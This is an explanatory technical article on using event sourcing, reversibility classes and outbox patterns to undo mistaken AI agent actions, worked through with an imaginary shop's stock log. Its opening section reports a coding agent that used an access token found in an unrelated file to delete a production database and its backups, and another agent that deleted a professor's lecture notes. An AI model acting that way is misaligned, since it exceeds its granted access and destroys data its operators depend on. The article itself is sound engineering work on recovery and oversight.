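# Event sourcing and replayable event logs as a basis for undoing AI agent actions

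## How event sourcing derives the current state from a log

In event sourcing, a system records every change to its data as a separate event in a log. It adds new events but never edits or deletes old ones, and it works out its current state by going through the log from the beginning. Business software used this method long before AI agents existed. It matters to people who run agents because the saved history gives them a chance to reverse what an agent did.

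### AI agents and their mistakes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages. The language model inside the agent produces only text, including tool calls, each of which names an operation and its arguments. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. A wrong tool call therefore changes something without anybody having to act on it, unlike a wrong sentence from a chatbot.

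Agents sometimes make large changes. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a platform for car rental firms. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. This deleted the production database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the agent also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. The files were recoverable through Dropbox.

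Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, it suggests that the great majority of agent actions could in principle be undone. Whether they can be undone in practice depends on what the system records, and many systems record very little.

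### Overwriting a table and keeping a log

Programs usually store a quantity as a single number and overwrite it when it changes. If a shop has 70 units of an item and writes off 60, the program replaces 70 with 10. The table then has no record of the 70, or of whether the missing units were sold, stolen or damaged. The consultant Martin Dilger, interviewed on Software Engineering Radio, made the same point about a table of users, which has a row for each person but no history of how that row changed.

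Microsoft's *Introducing Event Sourcing* compares two ways for a conference to track bookings so that it doesn't sell more seats than it has. The organisers can keep a running total and adjust it with each booking or cancellation, or they can store every booking and cancellation and compute the total from them whenever they need it.

A bank balance is the sum of the account's past transactions. Young (2021), in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, asks what would happen if it were only a number in a column. A customer who believed the balance should be 207 dollars when the column held 103 would have no way to argue. With a record of the transactions, the customer and the bank can add them up together and find the one they disagree on.

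### A stock-keeping log

The six events below come from an imaginary shop that sells one item. An agent handles damage reports, customers place orders, and an automatic rule reorders from the supplier when stock falls below 20.

| No. | Event | Details | Stock available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StockReceived | 100 units | 100 |
| 2 | StockReserved | order A, 30 units | 70 |
| 3 | StockWrittenOff | 60 units, by the agent, which misread a damage report | 10 |
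| 4 | SupplierOrderSent | 90 units, because stock is below 20 | 10 |
| 5 | StockReserved | order B, 8 units | 2 |
| 6 | OrderDeclined | order C, 25 units | 2 |

The 60 units in event 3 are in fact sound. Events 4 and 6 do not change the figure, since the supplier's goods have not arrived and a declined order removes no stock. They are still events, because a supplier now has an order for 90 units and a customer has left without the goods.

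### From command to event

An event begins as a command, a request for a change that the system may accept or refuse. Microsoft's naming convention phrases commands as instructions, such as "reserve two seats", and events in the past tense, such as "the seat was reserved". In AWS's *Event sourcing pattern*, a booking service receives the command Book ride, checks that the request is valid in the current state, and emits the event Ride booked if the command succeeds.

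The agent's tool call in the shop was a command to write off 60 units. The system read the item's past events, computed that 70 units were available, confirmed that 60 did not exceed 70, and appended event 3. Such a rule would reject a write-off of 80 units, but it cannot detect that an agent has misunderstood a document.

The event store is the database that holds the events. Programs may add events to it and read them, and it is the official record. A stream is the ordered sequence of one entity's events within the store. The six events above are the stream of a single stock item, though a larger system might well put supplier orders in their own stream. Streams tend to be short when designers limit each one to a single business process. Dilger cites ten to thirty events for a typical customer, perhaps a hundred.

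### The fold

Computing a state from a stream means starting with an empty state and applying the events one after another. Programmers call this a fold. In symbols:

state(n) = apply(state(n−1), event n)

Here state(0) is the empty state, which for the shop is zero units, and *apply* is a function that takes a state and one event and returns the next state. For stock available, its rules fit in a few lines:

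- StockReceived adds its quantity.
- StockReserved and StockWrittenOff subtract theirs.
- SupplierOrderSent and OrderDeclined return the state unchanged.

Running the six events through these rules gives 0, 100, 70, 10, 10, 2, 2. Nobody has to store these numbers, because anyone with the events and the rules can recompute them. The results are guaranteed to match only if *apply* depends on nothing except its two inputs. A version that looked up today's date or a current exchange rate could return something else tomorrow.

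Replaying the same events with a different *apply* function computes something different. Verraes's *A Functional Foundation for CQRS/ES* (2014) describes this computation as a left fold, which takes a function, the events and an initial value. It compares two such folds to two journalists who draw different conclusions from the same events. One fold over the shop's log gives the available stock, which is 2. Another, which uses only supplier orders and deliveries, gives 90 units on order. A third could list the customers the shop turned away.

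The result of such a computation, kept as a table or view for reading, is called a projection, or read model. According to Dilger, an event-sourced shop typically updates an ordinary table as each event arrives, and the product page reads the 2 from there instead of the system reading its whole history each time somebody opens the page. Unlike the overwritten table, this one is what Young calls transient, meaning that its owner is willing to delete it and rebuild it from the events. A snapshot is a saved copy of the state at a known position in the log. It is equally disposable, and it lets a computation start from that position and finish sooner.

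Replay rebuilds a state by applying recorded events again. It differs from re-execution, which runs the original commands again so that the system makes its decisions afresh. The code in Richardson's *Event sourcing* gives an order *process* methods, which take a command and return events, and *apply* methods, which take an event and change the state. Replay needs only the *apply* methods. When the shop replays event 4, it does not run the reorder rule and has no reason to contact the supplier; it only updates the state to show that an order went out. Re-execution would run the rule, and if the threshold had changed from 20 to 5 in the meantime, it would not produce event 4.

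### Fowler's statement and its three uses

*Event Sourcing* (December 2005), by the software writer Martin Fowler, describes a pattern in which "all changes to application state are stored as a sequence of events". Its example is a program that tracks ships. When the ship King Roy sails from San Francisco to Hong Kong, an ordinary tracker ends up storing only the ship's current location, Hong Kong, while an event-sourced one also stores the departure and the arrival.

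Fowler calls this a small gain, since the ordinary tracker could also keep a list of past ports. The larger gain comes from guaranteeing that every change to the data goes through an event, which Fowler says makes three things possible.

A *complete rebuild* means discarding the current state and rerunning all the events on an empty system. If the shop's stock table becomes corrupt, someone can delete it and rerun the six events to get the stock count of 2.

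A *temporal query* asks what the state was at an earlier time, and stopping the fold early gives the answer. Stopping after event 2 gives 70, the stock figure the agent had when it decided on the write-off. Dilger constantly uses temporal queries to fix bugs, rebuilding the state from the moment a user pressed a particular button. Programmers know such queries from version control, which lets them retrieve a program's source code as it was last March.

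Fowler's third use, *event replay*, deals with a past event that turns out to be wrong. The system reverses that event and everything after it, then processes the right event followed by the later ones. Most writers now use "replay" for any re-application of recorded events, so "retroactive correction" is a clearer term for recomputing the state as if a past event had been absent, different or earlier.

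Fowler's 2005 design also differs from later ones in that an event object carries out business logic, including calls to outside services, when the system processes it. Running the log again is therefore closer to re-execution than Richardson's *apply* is. Fowler's *Focusing on Events* (2006) grants that the whole pattern could be written in terms of commands, and that the choice of word does not really matter to a system's behaviour. The distinction between events and commands matters a good deal for undoing an action, because replaying a decision can have different results from making it again.

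The guarantee of completeness also separates event sourcing from an ordinary audit log, which a program writes alongside its real data. Young asks an audience who has an audit log, and then who can prove that it is correct. An audit log can lack an entry for months without anyone noticing, because nothing depends on it. An event-sourced system derives its state from the log, so a change that isn't recorded as an event never reaches the state.

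This assumes that commands are the only way to change the data. An agent with a database password can change the stock table directly, and the log will not record the change. An agent with a token that can delete storage volumes, like the one at PocketOS, can also delete the event store, so event sourcing alone would not have protected that company.

### The agent's run log and the system's domain log

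Software that runs agents commonly keeps its own run log, which contains the agent's messages, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. The domain log is the event store of the business system on which the agent acts. In the shop example, it holds the six stock events. Much writing on "event-sourced agents" concerns only the run log, so readers who want to undo something in a business system can easily misunderstand what these designs offer.

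*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents that appends all interactions to a log as immutable events. In *L3M* (2026), the log is an agent's only memory of its sessions, and rewinding a session or branching off a new one means folding over a shorter stretch of the records. According to the paper, what this recovers "is the conversation". *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which can rebuild an entire run from its log without calling the model again. A demonstration that researched three companies made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and logged 671 events. Nakajima acknowledges that a tool that changes the outside world does so only during the original run, and that replay reproduces only the record of the change.

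dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, comes closer to a domain log. Agents in that design may not write files. They submit structured proposals, and a deterministic program checks each proposal, writes the files and records the events. But the state that this program computes from the log is a plan of the project's tasks. In the larger of the two trials the log had 86 events, nearly all of them agents claiming tasks, agents completing them, and tasks or phases moving forward. Folding those events tells a manager which tasks are done. It does not bring back last Tuesday's version of a file. A later design in the same family, *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), draws the line explicitly: the original system governs what an agent does to a project, and the newer one governs what agents know about the conversation.

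In the shop example, the run log would contain the damage report, the model's interpretation of it and the call to write off 60 units. It would not contain events 4, 5 and 6, because the reorder rule and the customers produced them after the agent had finished. Rewinding the run to just before the tool call would return the agent to its state before the mistake, but the shop would still show 2 units in stock.

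The domain log has the opposite gap. It records that the agent wrote off 60 units, but not what the agent had read. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports on an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent could state that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, but found no note explaining why. A full run log would have held the photo of the list and the model's output at the step where the agent added the eggs, though these might still not explain why it did so. The domain log is the one that matters for undoing actions, while the run log helps people find out which events to undo.

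### Going back to an earlier point

Suppose the shop's manager discovers the mistaken write-off after event 6. The simplest remedy is to return to the last good state, just before the agent acted. Folding events 1 and 2 gives that state, which is 70 units.

Looking up that 70 is harmless, but continuing from it causes problems. The restored state omits events 3 to 6, which removes order B along with the mistaken write-off. Order B was a valid reservation for 8 units, and the shop will now offer those units to the next person who asks. The restored state also has no record of the order for 90 units that the supplier still holds, or of the customer the shop turned away in event 6.

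Restoring a backup of an overwritten table would do the same damage. The shop with a log is somewhat better off if the manager leaves events 3 to 6 in the event store, because someone can then list what the restoration dropped. Going back is often good enough when nothing worth keeping has happened since the mistake, as in a folder that one person edits, but a shop that stays open will have later events it needs to keep.

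Only some of the later events resulted from the mistake. Order B would have gone through whether the shop had 70 units or 10, but the supplier order and the refusal of order C happened only because the agent had made the stock look low. Going back to event 2 treats all three the same way. Later sections apply the other two remedies to the same six events. A compensating event counteracts the write-off but leaves it in the log, and a retroactive correction recomputes the stock as if the write-off had never happened.

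## Designing events and tools so that an action can be reversed

The shop's manager can work out how to correct the mistaken write-off because event 3 contains the quantity, 60 units, and the reason, damage. The developers chose to record those details long before the agent misread anything. They also chose which operations the agent could call and whether a write-off could trigger a supplier order. Design choices like these determine how much anyone can reverse later.

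### Recording a difference or a new value

Fowler's *Event Sourcing* compares an event that adds 10 dollars to an account with one that sets the balance to 110. Subtracting 10 reverses the addition. The event that sets the balance does not contain the old balance, so the system cannot reverse it from the event alone. To make such an event reversible, Fowler has the system save the previous value, or the difference, on the event while processing it. In his ship-tracking example, loading a cargo erases the record of which port it was in, so the load event stores that port in a field called *priorPort*.

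If event 3 had been StockLevelSet with the value 10, the available stock would be the same, but the manager would have to fold events 1 and 2 to find the earlier figure, 70. Fowler points out that replaying from an earlier state can always be used instead of reversing an event, though it may take much longer. Replay works only inside the event-sourced system, so an agent's tool that changes a price on an outside marketplace, for example, has to read and save the old price before overwriting it.

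The manager should not reset the stock to 70, even knowing that earlier value, because order B has since reserved 8 units. The right correction is to add 60, the difference between 70 and 10, to the current 2, which gives 62.

New values do have the advantage that sending them twice does no harm. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for coordinating agents that work on the same data, distinguishes a "blind write", which ignores what was there before, from a "read-modify-write", which builds on it. Repeating a blind write changes nothing further, while repeating a request to create an entry creates two entries. A difference is therefore easier to reverse but more dangerous to repeat. Before each write runs, CoAgent registers its inverse. For example, the inverse of applying a new configuration to a cluster of servers is reapplying the previous one.

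Sometimes the fact to record is the new value. If an employee counts the undamaged, unreserved units on the shelf and enters 62, the count has already corrected the agent's mistake, and adding 60 afterwards to reverse that mistake would produce 122. If a StockCounted event holds both the counted figure and the previous one, whoever plans the reversal would be able to see that the stock has been recounted.

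### Recording the reason for a change

A log of row changes would show the stock figure going from 70 to 10 and later from 10 to 2. The two entries look alike, but reversing the write-off puts sound goods back on sale, whereas reversing order B takes back stock promised to a customer. The event names StockWrittenOff and StockReserved preserve that distinction, and software can use it to choose a remedy.

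The inputs to a decision matter as well as its name. *Fixing bugs in Event Sourcing is hard, for real?* (Dudycz, 2026) describes an imaginary hotel in a city that raises its tourist tax from 4.50 to 7.00 per person per night on 1 April. New code, released on 12 March, applies the rate for the check-out date to every night, so guests who arrive in March and check out in April are overcharged for their March nights. The developers fix the code on 19 March and then have to find and correct the wrong bookings.

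If the hotel keeps only an overwritten table, the developers can search by the time each row last changed. The search returns 1,240 reservations. About 900 came from the faulty build, and the other 340 had correct totals but matched because someone changed a room or added a note that week. The repair script recalculates all of them from the current room prices, which the hotel had raised on 15 March. One booking that should cost 1,501 goes from 1,526 to 1,676. The script also replaces the last-changed time on every row it updates, so the developers can no longer use that time to plan a second repair.

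In the event-sourced version, one event for the same booking records the price plan that applied (180 a night under version 4), and another lists the tax charged for each night. The developers can compute the right total without guessing at old prices. Each event also carries the identifier of the software build that wrote it, so a search by build returns 900 events and none of the 340 unrelated records.

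Those 900 still need checking one by one, because some may not need correcting. Dudycz says the faulty code gives the right answer for a stay within a single tax period, and an employee may have already corrected a price by hand. The build identifier narrows the search, and the recorded inputs let someone check each result.

### Metadata for an agent's events

Dudycz's sample event includes a timestamp, a user, a build, a format version and two identifiers that help trace its origin. The causation identifier points to whatever directly triggered the event, and the correlation identifier is shared by everything that began with the same user action. An agent's events need several more fields, because the same software build can behave differently under a new model or a reworded prompt.

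| Metadata | In event 3 | Use when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run | the run that handled the damage report | finds the agent's other changes in that run |
| Tool call | the call to write off 60 units | leads to the model's output in the run log |
| Causation | the same tool call | shows the direct trigger |
| Correlation | the damage report | finds everything that began with that report |
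| Model and prompt version | the versions in use that day | finds other runs that may share the fault |
| Person represented | the employee who delegated the work | shows whose authority the agent used and whom to ask |

To find the effects of a single misreading, the manager would search by run. If a new prompt had told the agent to treat every scratched box as a total loss, the manager would search by prompt version instead and might find write-offs in hundreds of runs.

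Causation identifiers also miss some of an event's effects. In the shop's log, event 4 points back to event 3 because the write-off triggered the reorder rule. Event 6, the refusal of order C, points to the customer's order, which triggered it, but the shop refused the order only because the write-off had lowered the stock. If the manager followed the identifiers from event 3, they would lead to the supplier but not to the customer. To find the customer, the manager would need a record of what each decision relied on, or would have to recalculate the later decisions with the correct stock.

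Tool calls can carry some of the metadata. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and in the revision released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request includes the name and version of the calling application. The revision also removed the protocol's session identifier, so developers who grouped an agent's calls by session need another key. They can use trace identifiers, which can follow a call from the agent's application through the tool server to the systems behind it and which have fixed names according to the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application's name does not identify the model or prompt that produced the call, so the operator has to add those, and the event store has to save all of this metadata with the event.

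*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It argues that when an agent acts, the system must record what it would need to undo the action, because that information may not be available later.

### Deciding whether an operation has an inverse

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

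- *Idempotent* actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, so that performing the action and then its inverse leaves everything as it was. Creating and deleting a file is their example.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. A settled financial transaction is an example.

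"Read-only" would be a safer label for the first class than "idempotent", which can mislead. An action is usually called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to 110 is idempotent in that sense, even though it destroys the old balance.

Whether an operation can be reversed exactly depends on the circumstances as well as the operation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the previous state must be fully recorded; the agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help; and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

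An event store helps only with the record. In the shop, the manager also has the authority, but the write-off triggered an order for 90 units, which the supplier received. Without the automatic reorder rule, the same tool call would have met all three requirements. A developer who rates the write-off tool therefore has to check everything that reacts to its events.

Waghmare and Sufi turn these requirements into five classes and apply them to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

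| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | changes nothing outside the agent | act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | meets all three requirements | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights | ask each time | 39 |
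| R4, irreversible | reveals information, or destroys something for good | never act alone | 115 |

An operation takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. Rules can lower the class for narrowly defined arguments. An operator can also lower it to R1 by saving the previous state, but only if the software confirms the save before the call runs. Saving a copy of a private file before editing it does not lower the class of any payment, disclosure or automatic process that the edit triggers.

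More than a fifth of the tools are in R4, but Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls it surveyed as irreversible. The figures aren't directly comparable because the registry rates each available tool by its broadest effect, while Anthropic counted the calls agents made, many of which were harmless uses of powerful tools.

The ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, and 30 of them moved to a more serious class. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about who might have seen a change, but it still suggests that people should be most cautious about trusting a label of exact restoration.

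### The hints that come with tools

MCP already lets developers describe a tool's behaviour with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside entities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without hints is assumed to write, possibly destroy data, be unsafe to repeat and reach outside entities. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server, since the hints may be wrong.

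None of the four hints specifies an inverse, its cost or a deadline for using it. To see how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools. It was more serious for 85 of them and milder for 33. The hints could never produce R2, because no combination of them expresses "costs something to put right".

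If an operator required approval from R2 upwards, 61 tools would be treated differently depending on whether the operator used the hints or the registry. Under the hints, 20 of them would run without the approval required under the registry, and the other 41 would need approval that the registry doesn't require. Given the state of the registry, these figures show how many tools the two sources disagree on, but not which source is right. A company that runs both the agent and the tools doesn't have to wait for a new hint, because its developers could use custom fields in MCP's tool descriptions to name the tool that reverses each operation, the data it needs and how long the reversal remains possible.

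### Testing whether an undo restores the right thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on real files and databases. In the file experiment, an agent's tool edited a text file after the test program had saved a copy. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the edit, using four versions of the file that differed in character set and line endings. All four versions gave the same results:

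| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | restores the original | restores the original | restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | erases that person's work | stops, keeps that work | removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edits the same line | erases that person's work | stops, keeps that work | stops, keeps that work |

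Restoring the whole file has the same flaw as taking the shop back to event 2. Merging works better because it compares the versions and isolates the agent's change, much as the manager isolates the 60 units. If a procedure stops, the agent's mistake stays in the file until a person corrects it. In a fourth scenario, the test program could not save a copy, and the system did not make the edit.

For Git and the SQLite database, the researchers ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Undoing an agent's ordinary commit restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge, the same undo lost Git's markers for the pending merge. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A check that the agent's commit was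 still the latest prevented this by blocking the undo.

The database results show that deleting something does not always exactly reverse creating it. Dropping a newly created table usually restored the original state, but a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind. When someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the beginning and the end would have passed despite the lost row.

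To undo an update, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. They could not use the database's rollback command because the update tool had already committed its change by the time it returned. Their method worked when someone had since edited a different row, and it left the row alone when someone had edited the same one. In the shop example, the rule "set the stock to 70 if it is still 10" would not change anything, because order B has lowered the stock to 2. An instruction to add 60 would work and give the correct figure, 62.

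Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about undoing, so the results cannot show how often an undo fails in everyday use. They made the later edits one at a time, never during a restoration, and did not test crashes or simultaneous writes. Still, a single failure is enough to disprove a label that guarantees restoration in all circumstances.

### Scoring the way back before a call

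A class is a fixed label, perhaps adjusted for the call's arguments. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), software instead searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed call, and blocks the call if the sequence scores too low. A person first records how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers, and gives each entry a confidence weight *w* of at most 1.

- An exact inverse scores *w*.
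- An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a time limit, scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up irreversibly scores 0.
- An action with an effect on the outside world scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose putting the shop's stock back scores 1, and cancelling the supplier order has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The cancellation then scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and so does the sequence, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80. If undoing the call also required recalling an email, the sequence would score 0.

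Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service with six mostly small models in three domains. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in retail gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times. Returns can be hard to reverse, but customers may well have wanted the ones it blocked.

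It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse produced the airline gains. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change. Its gain of 0.087 was about the same as the full system's 0.080 in that test. POLAR never carried out the inverses it found, so the scores measure what its rules predict about recovery.

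Reversibility classes do not spare people many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs, along with a check for possible data leaks, to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. This would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 if every write had required approval.

### Changing the tools

Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools, not a better model or planner, can make it easier to undo an action that has already happened. This follows almost directly from how they define their classes, but it is useful because developers can control which tools an agent has. They propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. The ratio is a rough guide because it ignores how often an agent uses each tool. An agent with one tool for reading files and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.5, however many emails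 it sends.

They advise adding cancellation functions, making operations reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps. The shop could replace the agent's write-off tool with one that moves goods into quarantine, and have the reorder rule ignore quarantined goods until an employee has inspected them. The agent's misreading would then have produced a StockQuarantined event for 60 units and no supplier order, and releasing the units from quarantine would have put them back on sale. Order C would still have failed, because the shop cannot sell goods that are waiting for inspection.

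## Making sure each effect and its log entry are recorded together

Careful metadata and reversible tools help only if the log matches what happened. It can fail to match when one action requires writes to two systems, which programmers call a dual write. For example, a tool might update a database and then announce the change through a messaging system. If the program crashes between the writes, the two systems will have different records, and an undo based on the log may miss a change that was made or try to reverse one that wasn't.

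### A refund with a crash in the middle

Suppose the shop's agent also handles refunds, and it mistakenly refunds 40 dollars to the customer who placed order A. The refund tool has to both ask a payment company to send the money and append a RefundIssued event to the shop's log. To undo a refund, the shop charges the customer the amount in the event. If the tool crashes between requesting the payment and logging the event, the result depends on which it does first.

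| Order of steps | Moment of the crash | In the log | What happened | What a later undo does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then log | before the request goes out | nothing | no refund | nothing, correctly |
| Pay, then log | after the request, before the reply | nothing | perhaps a refund | nothing, though the customer may have the 40 dollars |
| Pay, then log | after the reply, before the append | nothing | a refund | nothing, so the customer keeps the 40 dollars |
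| Log, then pay | after the append, before the request | RefundIssued | no refund | charges the customer for money that never arrived |
| Log, then pay | after the request, before the reply | RefundIssued | perhaps a refund | charges the customer, perhaps wrongly |
| Either | after both steps | RefundIssued | a refund | recovers the 40 dollars, correctly |

The log is the same in the first three rows, so nobody can use it to tell whether the customer has the money. A restarted agent that finds no event might also issue the refund again. The customer would then have 80 dollars, but the log would hold only one event, so the undo would recover only 40.

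Kleppmann (2015), in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, argues that dual writes are a bad idea even when nothing crashes. Suppose one program sets a value to A in a database and then in a search index, while another program sets it to B. If A reaches the database before B but reaches the index after B, the database ends up with B and the index with A. Both programs receive success messages, so people may not notice the mismatch for months, and it lasts until someone overwrites the value again.

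Thorben Janssen's *Dual Writes* explains that reversing the first write when the second fails doesn't guarantee consistency, because the reversal can fail for the same reasons as the original write. If the first write was a message, other services may already have acted on it.

The traditional remedy is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator has both systems commit only after each confirms that it can save its part. Richardson's *Transactional outbox* rules it out because the database or messaging system may not support it, and because it ties the service to both. Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (2024) adds that the service would work only while both systems were running. A payment company is also unlikely to join a shop's database transactions.

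### The transactional outbox

The outbox pattern replaces the second write with a row in the first database. Suppose the shop has a separate purchasing service that places orders with suppliers, and that the two exchange messages through a broker, a program that stores messages and delivers them. When stock falls below 20, the following happens:

1. The stock program opens a transaction in its own database. The database will save all the writes in the transaction or none of them.
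2. The program writes the change itself, in this case the decision to reorder 90 units.
3. In the same transaction, it inserts a message for the purchasing service into a table called the outbox.
4. It commits the transaction. A crash before this point leaves neither the decision nor the message, and a crash afterwards leaves both.
5. A separate program, the relay, reads the message and sends it to the broker.
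6. Once the broker has confirmed receipt, the relay marks the message as sent or deletes it.
7. The purchasing service receives the message, checks that it hasn't handled it before, and places the order.

Developers often use Debezium, an open-source program, as the relay. Its default outbox table has five columns, which hold the message's unique identifier, the entity's type, the entity's identifier, the event's type and the message's content. According to Debezium's *Outbox Event Router*, one connector can read several outbox tables only if they have the same structure.

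At step 4 the order has not reached any supplier, so the stock program should record an event such as SupplierOrderRequested. It should append SupplierOrderSent, which is event 4 in the shop's log, once the supplier has confirmed. If one event covered both moments, a manager planning an undo could not tell whether the order was still waiting in the outbox or the supplier was already packing it.

Richardson lists the main drawback of the pattern as developers forgetting step 3. The pattern also does not record changes that an agent makes directly in the database.

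### How the relay finds new messages

The simplest relay queries the outbox table every few seconds. Richardson's *Polling publisher* recommends this method because it works with any SQL database. Querying more often shortens the delay before messages are sent but puts more load on the database. A harder problem is that the relay can skip messages when transactions commit out of order. Suppose one transaction takes message number 7 and another takes number 8, but the second commits first. The relay sends 8 and next looks for numbers above 8, so it misses message 7 when the first transaction finally commits. Decodable warns that polling relays can miss messages this way. One remedy is for the relay to hold each message until every transaction older than the one that wrote it has finished.

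Relays can instead read the database's own log, which lists changes in the order the database committed them. In Postgres this is the write-ahead log, which also serves for crash recovery. In MySQL it is the binlog, a separate log for copying changes to other servers. Decodable recommends this method wherever possible, and reports that changes typically get from Postgres to Kafka, a popular broker, in under a tenth of a second. With this method, the outbox table can stay empty, because a program can insert a message and delete it in the same transaction, and the relay will still find the insertion in the log. Postgres also has a function that writes a message to the log without using a table. The drawback, according to Richardson's *Transaction log tailing*, is that each kind of database needs its own solution.

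### Duplicates and order

If a relay crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent, it will send the message again when it restarts. Marking the message first would avoid the duplicate, but a crash before sending would lose the message. Relays therefore send first, which occasionally produces duplicates. This is called at-least-once delivery.

The receiver has to detect the duplicates. It can save the identifier of every message it handles and ignore any message whose identifier it has already saved. It should save the identifier in the same transaction as its own change, because otherwise it creates another dual write. Decodable points out that the list of identifiers keeps growing, and that deleting old ones too soon lets a late duplicate through. Decodable prefers numbers that always increase, such as each message's position in the database's log, because the receiver then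 stores only the highest number it has handled and discards any message at or below it. This works only if messages arrive in order and none go missing.

Recent software removes some duplicates earlier. The release notes for Red Hat's build of Debezium 3.4.3 list support, across all the core connectors, for writing each event to Kafka only once. That guarantee doesn't cover what happens after Kafka, so the purchasing service will still order twice if it orders from the supplier and crashes before recording that it handled the message.

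Message order also matters for undoing. Suppose the manager reverses the write-off after a minute, and the shop sends the purchasing service a cancellation. If the cancellation arrives before the original request, the service finds nothing to cancel, then receives the request and orders 90 units. Kafka divides messages into partitions and keeps them in order only within a partition, so the shop should send all messages about one supplier order to the same partition. Debezium's table includes the entity's identifier for this purpose.

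### What an event store removes

In an ordinary system with an audit log, a write-off changes the stock table and adds an audit entry, and a crash between the two writes can leave one without the other. An event-sourced system does not have this dual write. Appending event 3 is the shop's only write, which is why Richardson describes saving an event as inherently atomic. The stock table on the website is a projection, so if the program that updates it crashes, the program can resume from the last event it processed. arc42's *Transactional Outbox* gives the drawback as having to store data in a new way.

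Kleppmann proposes a similar arrangement for whole companies. Applications would write only to a log, and every database, cache and search index would be updated from it. These copies can lag behind the log, which can cause problems for commands that depend on current state. If the shop checked a write-off against a stock table that was two seconds out of date, it could write off units it had just promised to a customer. The shop avoids this by checking commands against the item's stream in the event store.

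The log can also serve as the outbox, because subscribers can read new events from the store and act on them. A company that forwards its events through Kafka still needs a relay, which has the same problems with duplicates and ordering.

None of this applies to the supplier or the payment company, which keep their own databases. A subscriber might read an event approving a refund, call the payment company, and crash before saving its place in the log. After restarting, it would read the same event and call again. The shop cannot add a table of handled messages to the payment company's system, as it can to its own purchasing service.

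Recording an action in both the agent's run log and the shop's domain log is also a dual write. If the agent's software crashes just after the shop appends event 3, the run log has a tool call without a result, although the stock has changed. Before trying again, the software can search the domain log for the tool call's identifier, which is stored in event 3's metadata. Finding the event confirms that the write-off happened, but if the search finds nothing, the command may still be on its way.

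### Recording the intention before the call

For a service that cannot share a transaction, the best available order is to log the intention, make the call and then log the outcome. The refund tool would append RefundRequested, with the amount and an identifier, and wait until the event store had saved it. Then it would call the payment company and append RefundSucceeded or RefundFailed.

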